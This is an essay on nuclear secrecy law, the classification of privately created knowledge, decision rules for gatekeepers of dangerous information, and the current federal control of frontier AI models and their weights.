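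Officials called this "negative guidance". Kissinger believed it did not need Congress's consent, apparently because no American would be handing over a design. But he planned to brief a few members of Congress on the possible French use of American underground test facilities. According to the American record of the conversation, he said that "no other subjects" would be part of the briefing.

Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger was more nervous. When he met Galley in September, he read aloud from the Atomic Energy Act and explained that the president had only limited authority over warhead help. He thought negative guidance would probably avoid the legal problem, but he called it "a delicate matter" and expected the Joint Committee to know the law's wording well. The Americans would keep a single file on the exchanges, and Galley promised there would be no written trace of what help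 France received. Scowcroft told Kissinger in a covering note that the Pentagon was worried about going ahead without a formal presidential determination (Scowcroft, 1973, *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*).

Schlesinger's worry seems justified. The first item on Galley's list was help in choosing the right one of three approaches to the primary, the fission bomb that sets off a thermonuclear weapon. An American who rejected two of them would have told the French which one was right, and he could judge the options only by drawing on Restricted Data. The best counterargument is that the French had invented all three approaches themselves and would still have to build the one they chose. That makes the advice less help than a blueprint, but hardly a different kind of help.

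Nixon had a lawful alternative. France had exploded a hydrogen bomb in 1968, so he could have argued that it had made the "substantial progress" required by the 1958 law, and sent Congress an agreement to share weapon data. But Congress might have rejected the agreement, and a public request would have alarmed West Germany, invited other allies to ask for the same, and raised doubts about America's commitment to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Nixon had just ratified.

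How much negative guidance the French got is uncertain. Kissinger wanted to use the offer to divide France from its European partners. He told colleagues that he wanted Galley to "drool", and rationed what France received. Relations then soured over the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, and at the end of 1974 a Pentagon official described Galley's new requests as "essentially dormant". In June 1975 President Gerald Ford authorised more help with missiles, including protection against nuclear effects and some basic knowledge of how weapons materials behave, but excluded Restricted Data. That autumn Kissinger's aide Helmut Sonnenfeldt was still telling the French that the White House had not approved negative guidance, because it might break the Atomic Energy Act.

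The evidence that Americans did eventually give such advice comes mainly from "The Covert French Connection", a May 1989 article in *Foreign Policy* by Richard Ullman, a Princeton political scientist who interviewed more than 100 former officials. His sources suggested that the collaboration was most intense under President Jimmy Carter. They also admitted that nobody could be sure what American engineers had told French ones over lunch and dinner once they had permission to talk. If so, the White House had lost control of the sharing it had worked hard to keep to itself.

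Ullman wrote that the programme had "almost certainly" violated American law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, President George H. W. Bush's administration confirmed the cooperation within a day but denied that it was illegal or covert. The administration cited the 1961 agreement, which Nixon had revived in 1972, and a 1985 amendment that covered the safety, security and reliability of nuclear installations. These agreements probably cover much of the help with planning, missiles and safety, but they do not obviously cover advice on choosing a warhead trigger. France also confirmed the help but insisted that its force remained independent.

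*The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help* (Burr 2011) showed that the first American documents, released years later, largely supported Ullman's account and moved the start of the programme back from 1973 to 1970. The documents released so far do not establish whether or when anyone gave negative guidance on the trigger.

### Who could approve, block and know

| Route | Who could approve | Who could block | Who had to be told |
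|---|---|---|---|
| Section 123 agreement | The president | Congress, by two-thirds of both chambers after a veto; either chamber, if the agreement is exempted from a criterion | Two committees, before the agreement takes effect |
| Part 810 authorisation | The Secretary of Energy | The State Department; Congress, only by passing a law | The Defense and Commerce Departments and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
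| Negative guidance | The president, with Kissinger acting for him | Nobody formally, if Kissinger's reading of the law was right | Nobody outside the executive, on the same reading |

The open agreement kept Congress best informed, but members still learned to seek other means of control, such as making China's agreement depend on a certification that two presidents declined to give. Part 810 left the State Department with a veto but took Congress out of the decision. This is sensible for the small technical jobs that make up most transfers, since Congress could not usefully vote on each training course. The Saudi approvals were different because they prepared the way for an agreement that Congress would later have to judge.

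In the French case, the law restrained officials more than Congress did. Schlesinger hesitated and Sonnenfeldt stalled because they feared breaking the Act and thought the Joint Committee might one day ask them about it, although the committee did not know what they were discussing. That restraint depended on a few people taking the Act seriously, and it gave Congress no way to know when it had failed. The public did not learn of the Saudi authorisations for about 15 months, or of Kissinger's offer to Galley for nearly 16 years.

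## Who controls dangerous knowledge that a private firm creates?

The warhead advice Kissinger offered France would have come from government laboratories, but the born-secret doctrine also covers knowledge the government neither paid for nor owned. The AEC always held that information could be secret from the start even if it arose "in the mind of a private citizen working in his own home". The quotation is from a study for Congress by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, printed in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980).

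Suppose a physicist with no security clearance and no government money works out a better trigger for a hydrogen bomb. Quist explains that the Atomic Energy Act allows her to have the idea but forbids her to tell anyone who is not authorised to receive it. Quist thinks she might not even be allowed to keep it herself, but Energy Department witnesses told the committee in 1980 that no statute prohibits mere possession. The committee concluded that the government could not make her submit her work for review.

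### What the statute covers

The main argument for the doctrine is that Congress defined Restricted Data as "all data" on certain subjects and made no exception for private work. The omission may have been deliberate, since in 1946 Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned the senators drafting the Atomic Energy Act that the Espionage Act did not stop people from passing on military information they had discovered themselves.

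But Congress never said outright that it meant to control private research. In July 1947 Attorney General Tom Clark told the AEC there was "considerable indication" that Congress had intended to. He admitted that applying the clause to private work was "not lacking in difficulties", and suggested that Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words, such as "whatever the source or origin". The AEC passed his letter to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which did nothing.

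Someone who creates Restricted Data has no power to release it. Section 2162 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code gave that power to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Energy Department now holds it. The department must declassify whatever can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Defense Department must also agree to the release of data on the military use of atomic weapons, and the president settles any dispute. Since 2013, the two departments have also been able to return some weapon-design information to the Restricted Data category after removing it.

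### Access permits

The 1954 Act opened atomic power to private companies. They needed Restricted Data to build reactors, and in April 1955 the AEC began issuing access permits. A permit lets a company use, in its own business, Restricted Data about civil applications of atomic energy.

The present rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* (1976). To get a permit, an American company has to show only a potential use for most data classified Confidential, but it has to show a need for Secret data. No permit covers Top Secret information or the design of weapons. Each employee who will see the data must also have a personal clearance. In return for access, the company gives up any claim for damages if the government later imposes secrecy on an invention that results from it.

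The permits also let the AEC avoid the legal question of whether it could impose its security rules on a company without consent, since any company that signed a permit had agreed to them. During the 1950s the AEC kept all work with Restricted Data under permits or contracts of this kind.

### The gas centrifuge

That approach came under strain in 1960, when several American companies wanted to develop the gas centrifuge. This machine spins uranium gas to separate out uranium-235, which can be used in reactors or bombs. The AEC worried that small, easily hidden plants could use centrifuges to produce bomb material cheaply. But private companies in Western Europe had done much of the recent research, and the AEC did not want American companies to fall behind.

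The AEC decided to allow private centrifuge research under permits. In April 1961 it added a condition that the permit's terms would apply whether or not a company wanted any of the AEC's own data. Hewlett points out that this implied private centrifuge research would inevitably produce Restricted Data, and that the government could control it. A version of the condition is still in force. A permit holder working on isotope separation must let the government use its inventions for reasonable royalties and must report on its progress every quarter.

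By 1964 the AEC's own contractors were far ahead of the private companies, and its staff proposed to end the companies' access to government centrifuge data. The companies would continue their own research under a new regulation, Part 26. The draft regulation stated openly for the first time that Restricted Data included information from a person who "may never have been engaged in any Government atomic energy activity". The staff had also considered banning private people from sharing or receiving centrifuge data, but rejected this because it would have raised "in the sharpest focus" the question of whether the government was taking property without paying for it.

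The AEC showed the draft to the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, before making it public. The Forum's members were less worried about the Constitution than about the AEC leaking their trade secrets to competitors, and the staff changed the draft to satisfy them. Wayne Barrett, a Justice Department lawyer, still objected. He thought that controlling private data was such a drastic step that Congress would have mentioned it if it had intended it. He also noted that the Act's rules on clearances were addressed to contractors and licensees, and that its power to protect data by regulation covered only data received through activities the Act authorised. Franklin Parks, the AEC's lawyer, conceded that these arguments had "substantial merit", but answered that Barrett was ignoring how badly Congress had wanted to protect "the secret of the bomb" in 1946.

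I think Barrett argued more convincingly about the AEC's power to regulate, and Parks about what Congress feared.

The New York City Bar Association largely agreed with Barrett after the AEC published the proposal in 1967. It said that all other defence information was "born free" until an official classified it, and called the AEC's reading of the definition "fragile support" for such a limit on private rights. The American Civil Liberties Union objected that the rule would restrain speech in advance. The AEC revised the text again, but the commissioners were still unconvinced in January 1969. They sent the legal questions to outside experts, and Part 26 never took effect.

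In the mid-to-late 1960s, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies that had held permits to stop their centrifuge research, and all four did, according to Quist. No court therefore had to decide whether they could have refused.

### KMS Fusion

Late in 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan research company and the parent of KMS Fusion, consulted the AEC about its work on fusion. The company hoped to heat small pellets of fuel with powerful lasers until they underwent the reaction that powers a hydrogen bomb. It wanted to produce energy, but the research could also help weapon designers, so the AEC considered the results born secret.

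After Part 26 was abandoned, the AEC went back to negotiating contracts under which no money changed hands but which gave it a legal basis for controlling what a company disclosed. Its lawyers had rejected this method for general use only two years earlier, partly because "control by a process of negotiation" seemed an inappropriate way to govern.

A patent application by Keith Brueckner, a physicist at KMS Fusion, shows how long such controls could last. He applied in July 1970 for a patent on fuel pellets, and the government imposed a secrecy order that October. It lifted the order four years later, but the Patent Office then refused the patent, saying the invention was useful only in an atomic weapon. A court reversed that decision in June 1980. The Energy Department had sided with Brueckner against the Patent Office.

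### The Progressive

Publishers had usually cooperated too. In March 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It", by Howard Morland, a reporter with little scientific training. He had worked from published material and from questions he put to government scientists. The Energy Department said the article contained Restricted Data. When the magazine refused to withhold it, the Justice Department went to court.

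Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction against publication on March 26, 1979. Morland argued that everything in the article was already public, but Warren found that it contained concepts nobody had published before. He reasoned that most judges would put the right to continued life ahead of freedom of the press if they had to choose.

To win the injunction, the government had to confirm in court that Morland's article was right. Defense Secretary Harold Brown swore in a public affidavit that the article correctly described, in general, how a thermonuclear weapon works. A weapons consultant swore that it went "far beyond any other publication" in identifying the design the United States used. Officials normally refuse to confirm or deny such articles, and several government physicists complained that the affidavits were themselves a serious breach of security.

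Meanwhile Charles Hansen, an amateur student of nuclear weapons, wrote an 18-page letter arguing that government scientists had already published the basic ideas. He sent it to three members of Congress and several newspapers. The Energy Department classified the letter, and the Justice Department tried to stop one newspaper from printing it. On September 16 another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it in full. Once the information was public, the government dropped its case, so no appeals court ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional or whether the Act covered Morland's work.

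A settlement in September 1980 released about 95 percent of the sealed court papers. The government agreed not to prosecute anyone, and the defendants had to pay their own legal costs of about $250,000. That March, Duane Sewell, an assistant energy secretary, had told Congress that the Act had been an "effective legal mechanism". Representative Paul McCloskey, a Republican from California, replied that it had not suppressed the information and asked whether the government's real weapon was the threat of using the law. Eric Fygi, the department's deputy general counsel, answered, "That may very well be true."

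McCloskey's account is more convincing than Sewell's. Essentially the same information was in print less than six months after the injunction. A prosecution would also have been difficult, because the government would have had to prove that a private citizen meant to injure the United States or had reason to believe the data would be used to do so. Government scientists had more to fear, since they could be fined for knowingly disclosing Restricted Data whatever their motive. When four physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator about the government's handling of the case, the department classified their letter too, then declassified it the day before a congressional hearing on the subject.

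### SILEX

Under a rule the Energy Department adopted in 1998, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department first used the rule on June 26, 2001, for certain information about SILEX, a process that uses lasers to separate isotopes and can enrich uranium.

The rule fits awkwardly with the doctrine that private data are born secret, since no official should need to classify such data. In practice, the rule gives a private inventor some protection because a senior official must take responsibility for the decision. According to Quist, the department's director of security affairs, who ranked lower, could declassify Restricted Data. Restricting a private person's information therefore required a more senior official than releasing the government's own.

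### Secret patents and voluntary review

Cryptography, the use of mathematics to protect information, never had a born-secret law. The government could compel secrecy mainly through the secrecy order, which bars an inventor from disclosing an invention described in a patent application. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must issue an order if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". It cannot lift the order until the agency agrees.

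Congress passed the Act during the Korean War and let existing orders run until six months after the national emergency ended. Nobody formally ended the emergency for decades, so this arrangement lasted until March 1979. The number of orders in force reached 6,149 at the end of 1958 and was about 3,500 in 1980. The House Committee on Government Operations found that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Inventors could claim compensation, but the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and had denied ten of them.

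Some secrecy orders on patent applications stayed in force after they were no longer needed. The Air Force declassified a radar-absorbing tile in September 1970, partly because destroying its secret scrap would have cost about $650,000, but the secrecy order on the tile's patent application remained until February 1975.

Secrecy orders also applied only to people who sought patents, so they did not cover academics who only wanted to publish a paper. In April 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist, after subordinates at the National Security Agency (NSA) made a decision that the committee thought the agency's director should have made. The committee called this a "bureaucratic mischance".

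The NSA therefore also tried persuasion. It worked with the Public Cryptography Study Group, set up under the American Council on Education, on a voluntary system in which researchers would show the agency papers before publication but could still publish if it objected. Many researchers were already sending the NSA their manuscripts. The committee summarised the agency's usual answer as "We'd rather you didn't publish this, but we can't tell you why," and warned that the agency risked exhausting the researchers' goodwill.

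Voluntary review was weakened by the NSA's secrecy. The agency had to persuade authors who were free to refuse, but it often could not give them a reason without revealing what it wanted to protect. Because the NSA also breaks foreign codes, authors could not easily tell whether it was trying to protect American communications or its own ability to read other people's.

### The December 2026 disclosures

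In 2026 the discoveries came from companies' AI models, and at first the companies published them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On December 2 the NSA urged organisations to upgrade their encryption and said that leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use. The Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies supported the call in a rare joint statement.

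Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a statement of their own that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. According to the statement, the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer federal standards designed to resist quantum computers. The firms had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

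The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) also reported a request to pause and wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. He wrote that the private talks began in the summer and also involved Google, to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

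The companies' statement did not mention a pause, and AFP took it as a sign that their tests were continuing. The companies defended such tests as the normal way to find out whether a system can be trusted. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

Goldwasser's objection is strong against a long pause, because the weaknesses have always existed and other laboratories can look for them. It is weaker against temporarily withholding the methods, because defenders can switch to the newer standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones, while an attacker would benefit greatly from the details. But independent cryptographers cannot check the assurance that there is no immediate threat. The companies also withheld the dates, so the public cannot tell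 how long officials knew before issuing a warning.

Even a careful announcement gives rivals useful information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that leading American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, concluded that the work had become secret, and urged Stalin to build a bomb. The companies and the NSA have told every rival that there is something to find. They probably had little choice, because people would not replace their encryption without a reason.

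VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models. He compared the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime" but approved of it as "smart, proactive thinking". He may be right, but outsiders have no record of which models the government stopped or why.

### When restraint depends on goodwill

In the nuclear cases, the government relied on consent more than the born-secret doctrine suggests. Four centrifuge companies stopped when asked, and *Scientific American* cut its article. The AEC preferred a signed contract to a test of its powers in court. But these decisions were not purely voluntary, because a nuclear company needed the AEC's permits and often its business, and the AEC could always threaten to use the Act.

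Compulsion worked best against people who wanted something from the government, such as a patent or access to data, and badly against Morland and Hansen, who wanted only to publish. It also heavily burdened people who had done nothing wrong, including inventors who waited years for a patent and scientists who feared prosecution for a letter to Congress.

Voluntary restraint was quicker and left the companies free to keep looking for weaknesses. In December 2026 it kept the methods out of print while the NSA issued a public warning, and it avoided a court case that might have confirmed the details. But it depended on two rival companies both choosing to stay silent. If either had insisted on publishing, a secrecy order would have been no use unless the company had applied for a patent. The government could have tried export controls or asked a court for an injunction, but it would have had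 no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act to show that the mathematics was secret.

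## Is it safer to have one gatekeeper or several?

The more people hold a piece of knowledge, the more likely it is that one of them will release it, even if all of them are careful and mean well. But if everyone must consent to its release, one mistaken refusal can keep useful knowledge from everybody. Economists and philosophers have worked out how often each arrangement goes wrong.

### The unilateralist's curse

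In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine a group of scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think it too risky to publish, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon become widely known. The unilateralist's curse is that a group will act too often if any member can act alone, because the most optimistic member decides for everyone.

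In the model, releasing the knowledge has a true value, which is negative if release would do more harm than good. Each holder estimates this value with some random error and releases the knowledge if the estimate is above zero. If each of N holders has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful release to be good, the probability that at least one releases the knowledge is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single holder then releases the knowledge about 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one holder releases it is about 50 percent with four holders and 82 percent with ten.

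Nobody in the model is selfish or biased. The same thing happens in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize most. Sensible bidders therefore bid less than their own estimate, and holders of a secret could likewise demand stronger evidence before acting. But to know how much stronger, they would need to know roughly how many other people hold the secret.

The group could instead let one member decide. Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary choice, such as the tallest member, removes the tendency to act too often, although the group then depends on that person's judgement. A majority vote does better because one extreme estimate cannot decide the outcome. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until they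 agreed on safety guidelines at a conference in February 1975. Such an agreement is much harder to reach among rival countries, where the most optimistic government can go ahead alone.

Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise a serious objection, which is that the majority can be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access presumably thought he should not. Many reformers and scientists also defied the majority and turned out to be right. The blog post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* concludes that people already have too many reasons to conform. It accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor there. *The Progressive* is a counterexample. Its editors published the principle of the hydrogen bomb because they thought nuclear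 secrecy was harming the public.

### Any one, most or all

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares ways of choosing between good and bad projects. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if any one member approves it. In a "hierarchy", each level sees only what the level below has approved, so a project needs every level's approval. In a committee, every member judges every project, and it goes ahead if enough of them approve. In these terms, a single gatekeeper is a committee with one member, while a hierarchy has several gatekeepers, even though Sah and Stiglitz call it centralised.

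Suppose three gatekeepers review proposals to share knowledge. Each wrongly approves 10 percent of harmful proposals and wrongly refuses 20 percent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. All three will approve a harmful proposal with probability 0.1³, or 0.1 percent, and at least one will approve it with probability 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1 percent. All three will refuse a harmless proposal with probability 0.2³, or 0.8 percent, and at least one will refuse it with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent.

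| Rule | Harmful proposals released | Harmless proposals refused |
|---|---|---|
| One gatekeeper decides | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three can release | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 48.8% |

Three gatekeepers deciding by majority vote approve fewer harmful releases and block fewer harmless ones than a single gatekeeper does. Requiring all three to approve stops nearly every harmful release but also blocks almost half of the harmless ones.

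Unanimity is better than majority rule if the expected harm at stake, H, is more than about 14 times the expected benefit at stake, B. H is the share of proposals that are harmful multiplied by the average harm of releasing one, and B is the share that are harmless multiplied by the average benefit of releasing one. Moving from majority rule to unanimity avoids another 2.7 percent of H and gives up another 38.4 percent of B, so unanimity is better when 0.027 × H is greater than 0.384 × B.

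Sah and Stiglitz's general formula gives the same answer. If each of n gatekeepers approves a harmless proposal with probability a and a harmful one with probability b, the break-even ratio is (1 − a)/(1 − b) × (a/b)^(n − 1). With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and n = 3, the ratio is (0.2/0.9) × (0.8/0.1)², or 14.2.

If one proposal in ten is harmful, requiring every gatekeeper to agree beats majority rule only when the average harmful release does about 128 times as much damage as the average harmless release does good. Warhead designs might well meet that condition, but medical isotopes almost certainly would not. Letting any one gatekeeper release the knowledge beats majority rule only if B is more than about 2.5 times H. Majority rule is best between these two thresholds.

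Unanimity is less necessary when gatekeepers make fewer errors. If each made half as many errors of both kinds, the break-even ratio would rise to about 34 to 1. Nobody knows the error rates of real officials, so these ratios are more useful for comparing rules than for choosing one in a particular case.

Alexander Hamilton made a similar argument without the numbers in *Federalist 73* (1788), one of the essays written to win support for the US Constitution. He defended the president's veto on the grounds that stopping bad laws was worth losing a few good ones. This assumes that H is large compared with B, and Hamilton did think that the states passed and changed laws far too often.

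### Gatekeepers who think alike

Three officials who rely on the same briefing may in effect be one gatekeeper. Suppose the three follow a shared adviser, who is as fallible as each of them, on half of all proposals and judge the rest independently. Requiring unanimity then lets through about 5 percent of harmful proposals, 50 times as many as if they judged every proposal independently. Party loyalty or a shared wish to please the president can have the same effect. In a comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reader imagines a population in which 90 percent take their opinions from one guru, so that one person's view looks like overwhelming support.

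A second gatekeeper adds most if it has its own experts and sources, and some reason to disagree. This is hard to arrange for secret technology, because the people who understand it have often worked together for years. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among only those able to act can favour enthusiasts, because people who think a technology too dangerous to build may never have developed the ability.

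Gatekeepers may also do their job worse when they know that others will check the same proposal. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz let each reviewer set a standard for approval that can depend on how the organisation makes decisions. If three reviewers became so relaxed that each approved 30 percent of harmful proposals, unanimity would let through 2.7 percent, about the same as a majority of careful reviewers. The later paper shows that reviewers who get only a yes-or-no signal, and whose signals are right more often than not, have no reason to vote against their signals, but it assumes that they still read the proposals.

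### Leaks and delays

Anyone the government consults about a secret may reveal it. If each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 6 percent with three people and 30 percent with 18, the size of the Joint Committee. In practice, a rule that many people must agree before a secret is released can give each of them the power to release it alone. Bostrom and colleagues likewise warn that discussing a dangerous discovery may spread it.

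A gatekeeper does not always need to hold the secret. The congressional leaders whom Truman consulted at Blair House in 1949 could leak his plan to share atomic information with Britain, but they had no bomb designs to leak. Officials can tell a committee who will receive the knowledge and what the recipient could do with it, without revealing the knowledge itself. But the committee then has to trust the officials' description.

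Delay also does harm, and its length depends partly on how the gatekeepers work. If the three gatekeepers in the example review proposals one after another and stop at the first refusal, a harmful proposal needs 1.1 reviews on average and a harmless one needs 2.4. Reviewing in sequence saves work but keeps harmless proposals waiting longest. A committee whose members all review a proposal at once does more work but can finish sooner. A fixed deadline also helps. Nuclear agreements have one, so members of Congress cannot block them merely by failing to act.

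### When a mistake cannot be undone

The same proposal may deserve a stricter rule if the sharing is irreversible. Suppose the expected harm at stake in publishing some knowledge is 50 times the expected benefit. In the example, that ratio would justify requiring unanimous approval. If the government could instead grant access and withdraw it in time to prevent nine-tenths of the harm, without losing any of the benefit, the ratio would fall to 5 to 1 and a majority would be enough.

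A refusal is usually easier to reverse than an approval. If the gatekeepers refuse a harmless proposal, they can approve it next year, and the loss is a year's benefit. This strengthens the case for caution, except when the benefit is urgent. For example, a warning about a software flaw does little to help a hospital that criminals have already attacked.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should usually pass it on for further work even if a computer model predicts side effects, because many later tests can stop it. He thinks society already controls the unilateralist's curse fairly well where it has such safeguards. He worries more about rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and wrote that future AI would combine all three. The drug example suggests that officials should share knowledge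 in stages where they can, starting with a few recipients whose access they can end.

### Why legislatures delegate

Congress cannot judge every proposal itself, so it must decide how much to leave to others. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, model this as a choice between two imperfect sources of expertise. Members can write the details into law with the help of a congressional committee, or leave them to an agency, which may know more but want something different. They delegate when the political advantages outweigh the disadvantages, and they can limit the agency's freedom with procedures.

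The model predicts that Congress will give the executive more discretion over complicated and uncertain subjects, and when the congressional committee's views are far from those of Congress as a whole, but less when the president's party does not control Congress. Postell (2023), summarising this kind of theory, adds that in that case Congress prefers to delegate to officials whom the president does not control. This is because officials who answer to a political opponent are less likely to share Congress's aims, and so need more supervision.

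Nuclear policy fits this theory only partly. In 1958 a Democratic Congress gave Eisenhower, a Republican, narrow permissions and kept a veto, much as the theory predicts. But Democrats held both Congress and the presidency in 1946, when Congress protected the AEC's commissioners from easy removal, and again in 1978, when it added strict conditions for civil agreements. Fear of the technology seems to have mattered more than party. The Joint Committee's members were also keener on nuclear power than many of their colleagues in Congress, yet Congress left the committee in charge for three decades.

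A legislature can also delegate a decision and require a report. Political scientists distinguish between "police patrols", in which legislators look for problems themselves, and "fire alarms", in which they wait for people affected by a decision to complain. Fire alarms take less effort, but they work badly for secrets because the people affected often do not know that anything has happened. The law therefore has to require the agency to report its own actions.

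A duty to report can work almost as well as a veto if the report arrives before the sharing and its readers have some power over the agency. It does not need a majority in both chambers, and the Supreme Court's ruling against legislative vetoes did not affect it. But officials can easily evade it if they can decide for themselves that a case falls outside it, as Kissinger did with the advice he offered France.

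### The case for one decision-maker

Hamilton gave the classic argument for a single executive in *Federalist 70* (1788). He thought one person would generally show more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than any larger group. Speed matters most when a danger is already spreading. Congress could not have cut off access to Anthropic's two models as fast as the Commerce Department did by letter in June 2026.

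But most emergencies of this kind call for stopping access, and the irreversible mistakes come from granting it. A law could therefore let one official suspend access for a few weeks but require several to approve a permanent release. This would not help when the emergency is a reason to share, as when an ally is at war, so the law might need a narrow exception.

Secrecy is a good reason to show a weapon design to only a few people, but a weaker reason to let one person decide who gets it, because gatekeepers can often judge a proposal to share a design without seeing the design itself. A president who consults nobody also hides the decision from people who might have spotted a mistake.

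Hamilton's argument about blame is perhaps the most persuasive. In *Federalist 70* he warned that dividing the executive would weaken public opinion as a restraint and make misconduct harder to detect, because each member could blame the others. But voters can blame a president only for what they know about, and the public learned of Kissinger's offer to France only after he and Nixon had left office. Anyone who decides secret matters alone therefore needs to leave a record that others can read. If several people decide, each should sign a recorded vote.

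### The case for divided control

The main argument for several gatekeepers is that they catch one another's errors. Dividing control also makes the quality of decisions less dependent on one appointment. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies organisations whose managers choose other managers, and finds that quality varies more over time when authority is more centralised. The person at the top can do a great deal of good or damage, depending on their ability. This matters especially when sharing is irreversible, because years of good decisions cannot undo one official's release of a dangerous design.

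Adding gatekeepers leads to more refusals of harmless proposals mainly when all of them must approve. If a majority of three independent gatekeepers decides, they refuse fewer harmless proposals and approve fewer dangerous ones than a single gatekeeper would. A harder problem is that the gatekeepers may all rely on the same advice. Three people with the same briefing may make worse decisions than one person who feels fully responsible.

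Divided control also offers some protection against favouritism, because a company that wants permission to sell sensitive technology to a friendly government has to persuade more than the president's friends. But if each gatekeeper has a veto, a company can keep a rival's product off the market by winning over just one of them, and a gatekeeper can demand an unrelated favour in return for its consent. Requiring gatekeepers to publish their reasons and allowing appeals would help with both problems, although officials will often have to keep some of the reasons secret.

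A rule that several institutions have accepted is harder for the next president to abandon. This lets companies and allies plan, and it probably helped the 1958 agreement with Britain to last. It also makes mistakes harder to correct, such as secrecy orders on inventions that stayed in force after they were no longer needed. Congress could have given each order an expiry date, so that officials had to justify renewing it.

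## Who decides who may use frontier AI models now?

The first federal rule on exporting AI model weights was easy for a new president to drop. The Commerce Department wrote it in January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, and Congress never voted on it. Trump's officials stopped enforcing it four months later by issuing a press release. AI companies then decided for themselves who could use their best models, until the Commerce Secretary forced two of those models offline in June 2026.

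### The 2025 rule on model weights

The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), added the weights of some closed models to its control list as part of a larger rule on AI chips. It set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training, a convenient measure because developers know the number before training starts. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that it measures danger badly, since better algorithms need fewer operations and further training that uses little computation can add abilities without crossing the threshold.

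The rule had large exceptions, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Open-weight models were exempt, and so was any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could send controlled weights anywhere except countries under an arms embargo. For other cases, the rule sorted countries into three tiers, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Exports to the first tier needed no licence. Licences for the second would normally be granted, and licences for the third, which included China, would normally be refused.

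The exemption for weaker closed models was sensible, because guarding weights is pointless when anyone can download better ones. It also meant the control would cover fewer models each time someone published a stronger open-weight model.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by putting them in the second tier. The bureau did not repeal the rule, which was still legally in effect a year later, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's auditors. The auditors found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to both houses of Congress. Members would then have had 60 days to reject it under a special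 procedure. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion.

The formal repeal took effect on November 19, 2026, as part of a new chip rule that also deleted the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. For 18 months the weights control had been a law that nobody enforced. The new rule makes it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in other countries, so the government now restricts the computing power that models need but has no standing control specifically on their weights.

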